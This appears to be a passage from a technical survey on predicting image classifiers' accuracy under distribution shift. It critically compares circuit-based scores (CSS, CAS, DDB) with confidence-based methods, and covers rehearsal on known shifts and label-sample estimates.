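Edges A and C have swapped places, so the rank correlation is 0.6. The two strongest edges in each circuit make up three distinct edges, of which only B is shared, so the overlap is a third. If every weight had instead halved, the rank correlation would be 1 because the order would be unchanged, although the distance between the two lists of weights would have grown. In the experiments, rank correlation tracked accuracy best, which suggests that the order of the edges is more informative than the size of their weights.

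Peng, Ma and colleagues tested CSS on many targets, using one network per dataset. The last column gives the rank correlation between the score and the network's accuracy across the targets, according to Paper Notes.

| Source | Targets | Number of targets | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS sketches | photographs, paintings and cartoons, each split into random thirds | 9 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides from two hospitals | other slides from these hospitals and slides from three more | 34 | 0.81 |
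| fMoW, satellite images | five regions in each of two other periods | 10 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet photographs | sketches, new photographs, and five corruptions at five levels | 27 | 0.96 |

The highest figure, for PACS, is the least informative because the nine targets amount to about three different shifts. Random thirds of the same set of paintings should give nearly the same accuracy and nearly the same circuit. Of the 27 ImageNet targets, 25 are corrupted photographs, on which most label-free methods do well. Camelyon17 provides better evidence because its 34 slides come from different patients and five hospitals.

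CSS needs a threshold to set off an alarm. Peng, Ma and colleagues made 39 altered sets of labelled images, with fog, blur, noise and stylised effects such as embossing. The company would first choose the lowest accuracy it can accept, say 80%, then find the altered set on which the network's accuracy is closest to 80% and use that set's CSS as the threshold. This needs labelled source images but no target labels.

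The threshold assumes that a given change in the circuit goes with the same loss of accuracy on real targets as on altered photographs, which may not hold. The satellite images changed connections across many layers, while the tissue slides mainly changed those in the deep layers. Peng, Ma and colleagues got contradictory results when they searched for a pattern of change that predicted accuracy on all the datasets.

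### Comparing class circuits from several sources

DDB and CSS both need unlabelled target data. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* proposes the Circuit Alignment Score (CAS), which needs none. CAS uses several source domains, which are labelled datasets with the same classes but different styles, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons. If the network recognises dogs in much the same way in all of them, it is more likely to recognise dogs in a style it hasn't seen.

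1. **Add adapters.** Insert small trainable modules, called adapters, at three or more late points in a pretrained network. Train the adapters and the final layer on the source data, and leave the rest of the network fixed.
2. **Find the important units.** For each class $k$ in each domain, set one adapter neuron or attention head $u$ to zero and measure the average change in the class's output $\hat y_k$ over the inputs $D_k$ that belong to the class:

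$$\Delta_u(k)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_k}\big[\hat y_k(x)-\hat y_k(x\mid u=0)\big]$$

   Keep the units with the largest effects in each layer.

3. **Connect them.** Set each of these units to zero again and measure how much the important units at the next adapter change. Draw an edge wherever the change exceeds a cut-off.
4. **Compare the circuits.** Each class now has one graph per domain. A graph kernel, a function that measures how similar two graphs are, gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The default kernel counts the small tree-shaped patterns that two graphs share.

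For two domains, the similarities form a matrix $S$, in which $S_{ij}$ compares the circuit of class $i$ in the first domain with that of class $j$ in the second. With $c$ classes, the score is the average of the diagonal minus the average of everything else:

$$\text{CAS}=\frac{S_{11}+\dots+S_{cc}}{c}-\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}S_{ij}}{c(c-1)}$$

Suppose the network has two classes and the matrix for photographs and paintings is as follows.

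| | Dog in paintings | Cat in paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Dog in photographs | .8 | .3 |
| Cat in photographs | .2 | .6 |

The diagonal entries average 0.7 and the off-diagonal entries average 0.25, so CAS, their difference, is 0.45. Cats are the weak class because their circuit changed more between photographs and paintings than the dogs' circuit did. The score lies between −1 and 1, and with more than two source domains it is the average over all pairs of domains.

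The matrix is more informative than the score because different matrices can give the same score. A diagonal of .6 with off-diagonal entries of .15 and a diagonal of .9 with off-diagonal entries of .45 both give a score of .45. In the first case, the network processes each class differently in each domain, which the paper calls circuit drift. In the second, its circuits for different classes resemble each other, which the paper calls circuit entanglement. On PACS, the matrix of a weak network showed confusion between dogs and horses and between guitars and people.

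The main test used 48 networks covering four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularisation. Each network learned from all but one of a benchmark's domains and then classified data from the remaining one. On PACS, the rank correlation between CAS and accuracy was 0.88. According to the paper's main text, the researchers measured the true accuracies by testing each network on the held-out domain, but a footnote attributes them to the repository of DomainBed, a public test suite for training methods. If the footnote is right, some of the accuracies may belong to networks trained without adapters.

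Two further tests examine whether circuits differ more when domains are further apart. In the first, photographs and paintings had the most similar circuits, with a CAS of .62, and photographs and sketches the least similar, with .28. Three independent measures of the distance between images also ranked these pairs as the closest and the most distant. The second test used an image generator to turn paintings gradually into photographs and trained networks on each stage. CAS fell steadily as the images moved away from the paintings. These tests show that circuits differ more when images differ more, but they don't show that a larger difference means more errors.

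### What the Circuit Alignment Score depends on

The paper presents CAS as a prediction from a trained network's weights alone, but the method also needs labelled source data, though no target data. The extraction runs labelled source images through the network thousands of times, about 2,400 passes per class for ViT-B/16. The adapters also have to be trained on source data, which the paper lists as a limitation. A company whose network has no adapters would have to add some, and the score would then describe the altered network.

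CAS also needs more than one source domain. With only one, it compares a circuit with itself, so it can't measure how the circuit changes between domains. Its rank correlation with accuracy was then between 0.39 and 0.52. With three domains, the correlation was 0.89 on PACS and 0.81 on Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects. With five domains, it was 0.79 on DomainNet. The company in the running example has only photographs, so it couldn't use CAS without first collecting labelled images in other styles.

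A theorem in the paper says how reliable the ranking is for a given number of domains $M$. Let $m$ be the average gap in CAS between two networks over all possible domains, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that gap from one domain to the next. The probability of ranking the two networks in the wrong order is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M\,m^2}$$

Suppose $m$ is .05 and $\sigma$ is .10. With three domains, the bound is 1.33, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 10% would take 40 domains. The theorem also assumes that the domains are drawn at random from the population that the target belongs to, but a benchmark's three or five styles are not a random sample. In the accompanying experiment, wrong orders became rarer as domains were added. But the researchers judged orders against the ranking from all the available domains, so the number of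 wrong orders had to reach about zero once they used them all.

Even a perfect ranking by CAS is useful only if CAS puts networks in the same order as accuracy does. The paper assumes this and checks it on its 48 networks. The rank correlation between CAS and accuracy ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 across the benchmarks and target domains, so the assumption holds approximately. Most of the ordering errors are between networks with similar accuracy.

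The assumption has theoretical support only for a network that is perfect on every domain. The argument is that such a network must have similar circuits for the same class in every domain. The proof requires that some inputs could occur in both domains, which is not true of photographs and drawings. It also requires a kernel that treats two circuits as similar when they compute the same function in different ways.

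Elsewhere, the paper requires the opposite. It argues that comparing activations can't predict accuracy under shift because it doesn't distinguish such circuits, and it counts CAS's ability to distinguish them as an advantage. The same kernel can't meet both requirements. A network could classify every image correctly and still get a low CAS because it uses different circuits for photographs and paintings. The correlations suggest that this is uncommon among these 48 networks.

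### The geometry of a network's features

Circuits are hard to extract and compare. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) suggest doing without them and using numerical markers computed from source data alone. They compare this approach to the use of cholesterol levels, which predicted heart disease well before anyone had worked out the biology.

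Each image gives a list of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, and the images of one class form a cloud of points in that space. Chou and colleagues measure how easily a straight boundary can separate the clouds. They project the clouds onto randomly chosen directions and find the smallest number of directions, $N_{\text{crit}}$, at which a straight boundary still separates them at least half the time. For $P$ classes,

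$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}$$

Here $D$ is the effective dimension of the clouds, $R$ is their effective radius, and $\Psi$ is a quantity between 0 and 1 called utility. These quantities give more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes, unlike ordinary averages over the points. With two classes, a dimension of 20, a utility of 0.5 and a radius of 1, $N_{\text{crit}}$ is 40. If the dimension falls to 10, $N_{\text{crit}}$ falls to 20, so the classes become easier to separate.

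Earlier work found that compact features go with higher accuracy on data like the source, but Chou and colleagues found the reverse for new classes. They trained networks of five architectures on datasets such as CIFAR-10 and tested them on datasets with different classes, such as CIFAR-100. Networks with almost the same source accuracy differed markedly on the new classes, and those with lower-dimensional clouds and lower utility did worse. They favour overspecialisation as the explanation. A network that squeezes all dogs into a tight cloud may have discarded the differences between terriers and huskies, which a later task might need.

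They then applied the markers to 20 ImageNet architectures, each publicly available with an older set of weights and a newer set that has higher ImageNet accuracy. For architectures whose older weights had higher dimension and utility, the older weights also did better on other datasets, so choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have picked the wrong set.

These tests differ from the company's task because someone with labels for the new classes fits a new final layer on top of the network's features. The markers therefore predict how useful the features are for learning new classes. They may help a company that expects to add wolves and foxes to its list of classes, but they haven't been shown to predict whether a network trained on photographs of dogs will recognise a drawn dog.

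### Circuits and attention in language models

Researchers have made similar predictions for language models, where the shift is often a change in the form of a question. In 2025, one group introduced circuit stability, which describes whether a model uses the same circuit for different versions of a task. In case studies on arithmetic and logical expressions, it predicted whether a model could handle longer problems, different problem structures and new combinations of familiar parts. It also predicted generalisation on questions about sports, which have no obvious step-by-step procedure. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning made its circuits more stable. Chou and colleagues also cite work from 2025 that uses a model's attention patterns on familiar inputs to predict its behaviour on shifted ones.

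*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) tests the idea on single problems. It measures how strongly a problem engages the units that a model uses for arithmetic in numerals. The model is more likely to answer a problem correctly in other formats if the problem engages these units more strongly. However, the entropy of the model's output when it decides on an answer predicted correctness as well or better, and clearly better in formats that are rarer in training data. Entropy can also be computed without identifying a circuit. The circuit measure still added some information beyond entropy in all three formats.

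The paper also acknowledges that its circuits are only sets of units that the problems engage, and that it doesn't link them to the procedure the model carries out. The model could use the same units for two problems but solve them differently. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which uses a circuit's preference between two answers to rank the model's individual errors, found that circuit size also matters. With the same small number of edges, the median AUROC was 0.65 for an ordinary circuit and 0.89 for one that extra training had concentrated into fewer edges.

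### When the circuit changes but the computation doesn't

All the scores that compare circuits assume that a different circuit means a different way of reaching the answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) challenges this assumption with evidence from language models. It argues that changing the inputs can produce many circuits for one mechanism, and that how different the circuits look depends on the level of detail at which one compares them.

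CSS could raise an alarm without any loss of accuracy, because an edge's weight depends on how much replacing its value with the average changes the output. Suppose a network recognises dogs mainly by their outline and uses colour a little. An edge that carries colour varies from one photograph to the next, so the replacement changes the output, and the edge gets some weight. In black-and-white drawings, the edge carries nearly the same value every time, so replacing it with the average for the drawings changes almost nothing and its weight falls to about zero. The circuit has changed, although the network's parameters are the same and it still relies on the outline. A two-sample test can likewise respond to a harmless change in the inputs.

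The choice of extractor also matters. In the comparison above, the best method on ImageNet was about three times closer to perfect faithfulness than EAP-IG, so the two must have found different circuits. That comparison doesn't show whether DDB or CSS would rank networks or targets the same way with both extractors. The CAS paper did vary how it compared circuits. With the same circuits from PACS, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.89 for the kernel that counts tree patterns, 0.82 for one that matches whole graphs by optimal transport, and 0.75 for one that counts shared paths.

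Chou and colleagues raise a related concern about circuits in general, that the data may not identify a single circuit as the right explanation of a behaviour. This matters less for prediction than for explanation, because a circuit score that reliably correlates with accuracy is useful even if it responds to something other than the mechanism. But it undermines the claim that circuits are more trustworthy than confidence because they reveal how the network works, so trust in the scores has to rest on their results across many kinds of shift.

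*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* measures how much of the difference between circuits from different domains comes from the extraction. On Office-Home, the average difference was 0.54, of which the researchers attribute 0.12 to extraction noise. The remaining 0.42 is more than three times the noise, and subtracting the noise improved the ranking of the networks. This shows that the circuits differ between domains, but not that the network reasons differently, because a change in what the inputs contain would also remain after the subtraction.

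A stricter response is to keep only the parts of a circuit that don't depend on the choice of images. Suppose the company has 1,000 photographs of dogs. It draws many random subsets of 50, extracts a circuit from each, and keeps an edge only if it appears in at least 60% of them. If someone replaces five photographs, only about 23% of the subsets contain any of the five. An edge that appeared in 90% of the subsets will still appear in at least 67%, so the company would keep it whatever the new photographs show. This guarantee covers only small changes in the data, so it doesn't apply when drawings replace all 1,000 photographs, which is the change the company needs to understand.

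## How the older and newer methods compare

The company could estimate accuracy with average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs only the network's outputs, or extract circuits, which takes much more work. The estimation errors reported in earlier sections don't show which is better, because most studies used their own networks and shifts. A fair comparison runs every method on the same networks and targets. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, which introduced the Circuit Alignment Score (CAS), includes such a comparison, and it covers more families of methods than any other described so far.

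### A common test on 48 networks

The researchers trained 48 networks on all but one of a benchmark's styles and used the remaining style as the target. They then checked how well CAS and 23 other scores predicted accuracy on the target. They did this on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet.

The table shows selected scores. For each benchmark, it gives the Spearman rank correlation with true accuracy (ρ), then the mean absolute error in percentage points. Three rows cover only vision transformers (ViT), the networks for which Peng, Ma and colleagues designed Dependency Depth Bias (DDB) and the Circuit Shift Score (CSS).

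| Method | PACS, ρ | PACS, error | Office-Home, ρ | Office-Home, error | DomainNet, ρ | DomainNet, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation accuracy | 0.73 | 4.96 | 0.68 | 4.85 | 0.62 | 5.27 |
| Entropy of the outputs on the target | 0.66 | 5.14 | 0.61 | 5.33 | 0.54 | 5.82 |
| Difference of confidences (DoC) | 0.63 | 5.26 | 0.58 | 5.54 | 0.50 | 6.10 |
| ATC | 0.58 | 5.31 | 0.53 | 5.89 | 0.47 | 6.31 |
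| ALine-D | 0.72 | 4.85 | 0.67 | 4.92 | 0.60 | 5.40 |
| Projection norm | 0.65 | 5.72 | 0.59 | 5.47 | 0.52 | 5.96 |
| DDB (ViT) | 0.89 | 3.02 | 0.79 | 3.89 | 0.63 | 4.48 |
| CSS (ViT) | 0.98 | 2.09 | 0.81 | 5.34 | 0.70 | 9.97 |
| CAS (ViT) | 0.91 | 2.11 | 0.83 | 3.78 | 0.74 | 4.37 |
| CAS | 0.88 | 2.14 | 0.82 | 3.87 | 0.79 | 4.08 |

The circuit scores ranked networks best on all three benchmarks, although DDB led only narrowly on DomainNet. Among the other 21 scores, the simplest, accuracy on held-out source images, ranked networks best on every benchmark. It beat every score that uses unlabelled target data, including ATC and ALine-D.

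This is less surprising for ALine-D than it looks, because the simpler version, ALine-S, ranks networks by source accuracy. ALine-D can improve on that order only through the networks' agreements on the target, which didn't help here. The validation images also came from three styles on PACS and Office-Home and from five on DomainNet. The company's validation set contains only photographs, so accuracy on it may be less predictive of accuracy on drawings.

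Scores computed mainly from the weights did badly. On PACS, the rank correlation was 0.37 for the path norm, 0.21 for the distance of the weights from their starting values, and −0.19 for spectral complexity. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) reports a similar failure without distribution shift. It resets layers of an ImageNet vision transformer to random values and compares such metrics with test accuracy. Accurate networks often had the same metric values as networks at chance level, and $R^2$ was close to zero for every metric.

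### Results by style and the choice of a network

The company is most interested in sketches, which were the hardest target on PACS. The table gives the rank correlation for each held-out style.

| Method | Photographs | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Projection norm | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| ALine-D | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
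| CAS | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

CAS has its largest lead on sketches, where it beats ALine-D by 0.22. This breakdown leaves out the strongest simple alternative on average, source validation accuracy. Source validation accuracy could score well above 0.61 on sketches, as it did in *Inside-Out*.

The researchers also ranked the 48 networks by each score. The most accurate network on PACS cartoons was in the top five by CAS, the top seven by validation accuracy and the top 18 by ATC. A random order would put it in the top 18 more than a third of the time, so ATC was hardly useful here.

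CAS has a small advantage over validation accuracy, and it comes from one target, the style on which CAS had its highest correlation. The advantage would also save the company little, because the company would label some drawings to compare the shortlisted networks, and it could use the same labelled drawings for five networks or seven.

### What the errors in percentage points mean

A CAS of 0.45 has to be converted into an accuracy before its error can be measured in percentage points. The researchers state that mean absolute error "applies only to calibrated predictors", meaning ATC, ALine-D and the projection norm. But they list it for every score, and the paper's main text doesn't explain the conversion.

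The Jacobian norm, which measures how sensitive the outputs are to the inputs, had a rank correlation of 0.02 with accuracy on all three benchmarks, so it contains almost no information about accuracy. Its error was still only 9.2 to 9.5 points, probably because the conversion gave every network an estimate near the pool's average accuracy. If so, guessing the same accuracy for every network would also give an error of roughly 9 or 10 points. ATC's error of 5.3 points on PACS is a little more than half of that.

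If the conversion was a line fitted to the networks' true target accuracies, a user without target labels couldn't repeat it, and the reported errors would be too low. The row for source validation accuracy also suggests some adjustment. Without adjustment, source accuracy overestimates target accuracy by however much the network loses on the target, so an error of 5 points on PACS would mean that the networks lost only about 5 points. In *Inside-Out*, networks trained on one PACS style lost 22 to 34 points on the others, depending on their pretraining. Training on three styles reduces the loss, but probably not to 5 points.

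The errors in the table are also far from those in other studies. Roschewitz and Glocker found that ATC was off by 46 points for networks trained on PACS photographs, compared with 5.3 in the table. Their networks learned from one style instead of three, which must explain part of the difference. The company also has one style, so its error is likely to be closer to 46 points.

On DomainNet, CSS ranked networks better than any score outside the circuit family, with a rank correlation of 0.70, but its accuracy estimates had an error of 10.0 points, larger than that of every other score except spectral complexity. This may be because the DomainNet styles differed too much from the labelled shifted images that the researchers used to convert CSS into an accuracy. A company with a single network has nothing to rank, so the error matters more to it, despite the doubts about how the researchers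 calculated it.

### How fair the comparison is

The researchers who proposed CAS also ran the test and chose the networks, and the choice of networks matters. Networks with ordinary training clustered at low CAS and low accuracy, while those trained with invariant risk minimisation, which penalises features that work differently in different domains, clustered at high CAS and high accuracy. The paper acknowledges that CAS differs much more between networks with different training methods than between networks with the same one, so networks trained differently are easier to rank correctly.

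Training methods rarely differ this clearly in accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who built the DomainBed test suite, reported in 2021 that ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods when they tuned every method carefully. If the company's five networks all had ordinary training, CAS might have much more trouble ranking them.

Some results partly address this objection. For a fixed architecture, the rank correlation between CAS and accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.95 across training methods and regularisation. For a fixed training method, it was between 0.89 and 0.96. However, the researchers didn't fix both at once, which would most closely match a company choosing among similar candidates.

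The methods also need different things, as the following table shows.

| Method | What it needs besides the network |
|---|---|
| Source validation accuracy | labelled source images |
| ATC | labelled source images and unlabelled target images |
| DoC with a fitted line | the same, plus labelled data from other shifts |
| ALine-D | the same as ATC, plus a pool of networks (all 48 in this test) |
| Projection norm | source and target images, and two extra training runs for each held-out style |
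| DDB | unlabelled target images |
| CSS | source and target images, plus labelled shifted images to set the scale |
| CAS | labelled images in several source styles, and adapters trained on them |

CAS needs no target images, so it has an advantage if the company doesn't yet have any drawings. But it ranks networks poorly when there is only one source style, so validation accuracy is probably the better guide for a company that has only photographs.

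The CAS paper's PACS results for DDB and CSS may not come from the same experiment as its other results. According to Paper Notes, *Inside-Out* reports a rank correlation of 0.897 and an $R^2$ of 0.862 for DDB, and 0.983 and 0.912 for CSS. The CAS paper lists the same values cut to two decimal places (0.89 and 0.86 for DDB, 0.98 and 0.91 for CSS), which suggests that they were copied.

If the PACS and DDB figures for CSS come from *Inside-Out*, the CSS row measures something different from the other rows. The PACS figure in *Inside-Out* shows how well CSS ranks nine sets of images by their difficulty for one network, whereas the CAS row shows how well CAS ranks networks. The DDB figure would come from 144 vision transformers, each trained on one style. *Inside-Out* didn't cover Office-Home or DomainNet, so the CSS figures for those must come from new experiments.

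CKA, SVCCA and RSA, three standard measures of how similar a network's activations are on two sets of inputs, had rank correlations of 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14 on PACS. But the researchers applied all three to numerical summaries of the circuits, so the low figures don't show how well the measures work in their normal use.

The table lists no margins of error. By a standard approximation, a rank correlation of 0.73 measured on 48 networks has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.56 to 0.84, and one of 0.58 has an interval of 0.35 to 0.75. The ranking of validation accuracy, ALine-D and ATC is therefore uncertain. The interval for CAS on PACS, 0.79 to 0.93, does not overlap ATC's but slightly overlaps that of validation accuracy. If the rows marked "ViT" cover only the 12 vision transformers in the pool, the interval for a correlation of 0.89 is 0.63 to 0.97, and the differences between those rows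 mean very little.

The researchers assess significance with permutation tests, which shuffle the data to see how often chance alone produces a result at least as strong. They use only ten shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 9%, and no result could reach the usual 5% level.

### Two other comparisons

*Inside-Out* compares DDB with older scores on its 26 tasks, using only vision transformers. The table shows each score's rank correlation with target accuracy, averaged from the per-task results in the supplement. Meta-distribution energy is the score from Peng, Zou and colleagues.

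| Benchmark | Source accuracy | Average confidence | Meta-distribution energy | ATC | DDB-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, 12 tasks | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Terra Incognita (animal photographs), 12 tasks | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides), 2 tasks | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

This supports the CAS paper's finding that source accuracy ranks networks better than ATC on PACS. The same was true on Terra Incognita, but on Camelyon17 the order reversed. Baek and colleagues found that source and target accuracy were only weakly related on Camelyon17, so it makes sense that scores using target images did better there. A company can't tell in advance which kind of score will rank its networks better unless it has several networks and can check whether their agreement rates on source and target data follow a line.

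DDB-out beat source accuracy on 23 of the 26 tasks, but its average lead on PACS was only 0.02. For networks trained on photographs, the lead was between 0.01 and 0.03, so extracting circuits would hardly have changed the company's choice. The lead was larger on Terra Incognita and Camelyon17, where source accuracy was a weaker predictor.

For monitoring one network across many targets, Paper Notes gives the best older score on each dataset next to CSS.

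| Targets | CSS, ρ | Best older score, ρ |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, 9 sets | 0.98 | 0.62 (ATC) |
| Camelyon17, 34 slides | 0.81 | 0.27 (meta-distribution energy) |
| fMoW satellite images, 10 sets | 0.75 | 0.72 (meta-distribution energy) |
| ImageNet, 27 sets | 0.96 | 0.96 (ATC) |

Nearly all of the advantage comes from Camelyon17 and PACS, and the nine PACS sets are weak evidence because they are closely related. On ImageNet, ATC did as well with a small fraction of the computation.

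The abstract of *Inside-Out* sums up these results as average improvements of 13.4% for DDB and 34.1% for CSS. These are absolute differences in a combined score with a maximum of 1, the average of $R^2$ and two rank correlations. According to Paper Notes, the score rises from 0.632 to 0.766 for choosing a network (DDB) and from 0.470 to 0.811 for monitoring (CSS). The conference's page for *Inside-Out* lists 11.0% and 45.3% instead, perhaps from an earlier version, so neither average should carry much weight.

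Li and colleagues, who proposed FRAP, ran a third comparison. They tested only estimates of accuracy, not rankings, and used only convolutional networks. Their baselines included ATC, DoC, the projection norm, disagreement between training runs, and confidence optimal transport along with its thresholded version, COTT. They did not include circuit scores. FRAP with CLIP had a slightly lower average error than COTT, but it came first on only six of the 18 targets.

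In the CAS paper, DoC had a slightly smaller error than ATC on all three benchmarks. Li and colleagues instead found that ATC had a much smaller error than DoC, as Garg and colleagues had on natural shifts of ImageNet. The CAS researchers fitted a regression for DoC, which probably accounts for part of the difference between the results.

Whether ATC outperforms average confidence also depends on the measure. ATC's estimates were closer to the truth than those from average confidence in the comparison by Li and colleagues, but average confidence ranked networks better on two of the three benchmarks in *Inside-Out*.

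The CAS paper leaves out confidence optimal transport and COTT, which did best among the older methods in several earlier studies. Li and colleagues leave out every circuit score. Each paper presents its own method as an advance on the state of the art, but their tests don't show whether CAS estimates accuracy better than COTT.

### Tests by other groups

At least six groups besides its inventors have tested ATC, and its average errors ranged from about 1 point on corrupted CIFAR-10 images to 50 points on house numbers. These results are unflattering, but they show users where the method fails. The circuit scores have a much shorter test record.

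The CAS paper's experiments on Office-Home and DomainNet are the closest thing to an outside check of DDB and CSS. Both scores did worse on these datasets than on PACS, and on DomainNet their rank correlations fell to 0.63 for DDB and 0.70 for CSS. The group that ran the experiments was promoting a rival method, so it had less reason to tune DDB and CSS than their inventors did. The rank correlation of CAS also fell on DomainNet, from 0.88 to 0.79. All the figures for CAS come from the group that proposed it, so an outside test on networks with similar training would be especially useful.

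### Questions without a common test

The tests above concern a network's accuracy on a whole dataset. For detecting individual wrong predictions, the widest comparisons are by Jaeger and colleagues and by Shin and Kim, who each tested many scores on the same shifted images. Shin and Kim tested only scores that need no retraining, and didn't include DECIDER, the self-training ensembles of Chen and colleagues, or the detectors trained on a network's activations.

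New detectors keep appearing outside these benchmarks. *LogitDynamics* (Beigelman and Freiman, 2026) predicts a vision transformer's errors from how the evidence for each class changes from layer to layer. *Circuit Condensation*, which ranks a language model's errors, compares circuits only with one another. It can't fairly compare them with the model's own preference between two answers, because that preference defines the errors and would score perfectly.

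The condensed circuit beat an ordinary one of the same size in 10 of 11 cases. At full size the ordinary circuit often did better, but it used between 1.3 and 500 times as many edges. Neither result shows whether a circuit would find errors that plain confidence scores miss.

Domino's planted test cases come closest to a standard benchmark for slice-finding methods. Yu and colleagues used the public cases to compare four methods, but the CB-SLICE and GH-ESD papers used their own test data, and Domino's precision on Waterbirds differed widely between those two papers. Johnson and colleagues tested whether people draw the right conclusions from slices, but only for Domino and PlaneSpot. All these comparisons use the same kind of labelled data that the method searched, so none of them shows whether a slice found in photographs is still a weak spot in drawings.

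Methods that trace errors to a change in the data are harder still to compare, because nobody knows the true cause of most natural shifts. Mandoline, SEES and the method of Leest and colleagues were all tested on how accurately they estimate accuracy, but each on different data. A good estimate also doesn't prove that the method found the right cause. A common test could use faults that researchers introduce deliberately, as Leest and colleagues did, but the results might not carry over to unplanned faults. Singh and colleagues checked their diagnosis more directly in their hospital example, where correcting the suspected fault removed the significant losses from changed inputs.

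## Choosing a method and checking the result with a few labels

No published comparison covers all these methods on the same shifts, so a company has to choose based on what it has available and what it wants to know. The table gives a starting point for each case. The last column lists warning signs, because a failing method still returns a plausible-looking number.

| What the user has | What the user wants to know | Method | Assumption | Sign that it is failing |
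|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, source data, 10 to 200 target inputs | Is the shift doing harm? | D3M, or Detectron with access to the training data | Classifiers that fit the source equally well disagree more where accuracy has fallen | Alarms on past shifts that did no harm |
| One network, validation set, at least several hundred target inputs | How accurate is the network? | ATC with a distance check, or COTT if class proportions are stable | Errors still show up as low confidence (ATC) or as odd class proportions (COTT) | ATC and COTT differ widely, or many inputs lie far from the training data |
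| The same, but some classes have become more common | Accuracy and the new class proportions | Black box shift estimation | Each class looks as it did | Negative class shares |
| One network, source data, thousands of target inputs | How high could the error be? | DIS² | A trained critic disagrees with the network at least as much as the true labels do | The critic hardly disagrees even on visibly unfamiliar inputs |
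| At least 3 networks, better 15 | How accurate is each one? | ALine-D | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line | Agreement rates scatter around the line |
| Several networks, one source domain | Which one to use? | Source validation accuracy, plus DDB for vision transformers with accessible internals | The order on the source carries over | Agreement rates scatter around the line |
| Several networks with accessible internals, at least 3 labelled source domains, no target inputs | Which one to use? | CAS | Networks with stable circuits are more accurate | Wrong order on a held-out source domain |
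| One network | Which predictions are wrong? | Confidence, or CANARY with the training images' features | Wrong predictions are less confident or less typical of their class | Labelled checks find errors among the most confident predictions |
| Labelled validation set | Which kinds of input fail? | Domino or MCSD | Groups that fail in the source also fail in the target | Accuracy on the complete group is normal |
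| Labelled source data with named properties or pipeline logs | Why did accuracy fall? | Slice reweighting, or reproducing the logged faults | Accuracy within each slice is unchanged, or the logs record every fault | The target contains a slice that the source lacks |

A company with only a few dozen drawings should simply label them all.

### Rehearsing on a known shift

A company can test its methods on a shift for which it already has labels. It hides the labels, runs the whole diagnosis without them, and then checks the results against them. The tests on held-out styles in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* can serve as a template.

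1. **Pick the shift.** It could be last winter's photographs, which staff have since labelled, or a public set of labelled drawings that shares some of the company's classes. The network must not have trained on these images. If it has, the company needs to retrain it without them, and the rehearsal then tests a close relative of the deployed network.
2. **Fix the settings.** Write down every threshold before looking at the labels.
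3. **Run everything.** This includes the alarm, the accuracy estimate, the ranking of predictions, the suspected slices and the supposed cause.
4. **Uncover the labels.** Check whether accuracy really fell, how far off the estimate was, how many errors ranked near the bottom and whether the suspected slices did worse.

It is worth rehearsing on a harmless shift too, to see how often the alarm sounds for nothing.

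Success in a rehearsal shows only that a method suits the shift that was rehearsed. When Leest and colleagues simulated a change in subscribers' behaviour, reweighting estimated the F1 score much more accurately than assuming it was unchanged, which gave an error of 0.12. A company that rehearsed only this shift would therefore choose reweighting. But when a failed match caused the shift, assuming an unchanged score was more accurate than reweighting, with an error of 0.09. With both changes at once, the errors were 0.06 for the unchanged score, 0.11 for reweighting and 0.36 for optimal transport.

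More rehearsals make it more likely that one resembles the real shift, but they can't settle the question. The same unlabelled drawings could have different correct labels, and another dataset's labels don't show which are right. A company that tries ten methods on one rehearsal and keeps the best is also likely to overestimate that method, since part of its lead may be luck. A failed rehearsal is more informative. If a method is off by 20 points on sketches from a public collection, the company has good reason not to rely on it for its own sketches.

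### What a few labels are worth

If someone labels $n$ drawings chosen at random from the target, the share that the network classified correctly estimates its accuracy $a$ there. The estimate is right on average for any kind of shift. Its 95% interval is approximately

$$\hat a\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 80%, 200 labels give an interval of about 5.5 points on either side, and it takes 800 labels to halve that. The formula is unreliable for very small samples or accuracies close to 100%. If the network is right on all of 20 labelled drawings, the formula gives an interval of zero width, although a network with an accuracy of 86% would get all 20 right about one time in 20.

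Papers on label-free methods report the mean absolute error, so it helps to put random labels on the same scale. For a sample that isn't tiny, the average error $e$ of the labelled estimate, and the number of labels that achieves it, are

$$e\approx\sqrt{\frac{2a(1-a)}{\pi n}}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad n\approx\frac{2a(1-a)}{\pi e^2}$$

If a network's accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 41 random labels is off by about 5 points on average, and one from 222 labels by about 2.1 points. Very few labels are needed to beat label-free methods where those methods fail badly. An estimate from two random labels is off by at most 30 points on average, whatever the accuracy, whereas ATC was off by 46 points for networks trained on PACS photographs.

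Comparing average errors in this way favours the label-free methods in one respect. Their averages come from past benchmarks and may not apply to the company's drawings, whereas the interval from random labels does. The sample must be random, because if staff label the drawings that are easiest to recognise, the estimate will probably be too high.

### Labelling the suspects first

If the company labels drawings at random, most of its labelling budget goes to drawings that the network gets right. It could label more of the drawings it suspects the network gets wrong, but it then has to correct its error estimate for that selection.

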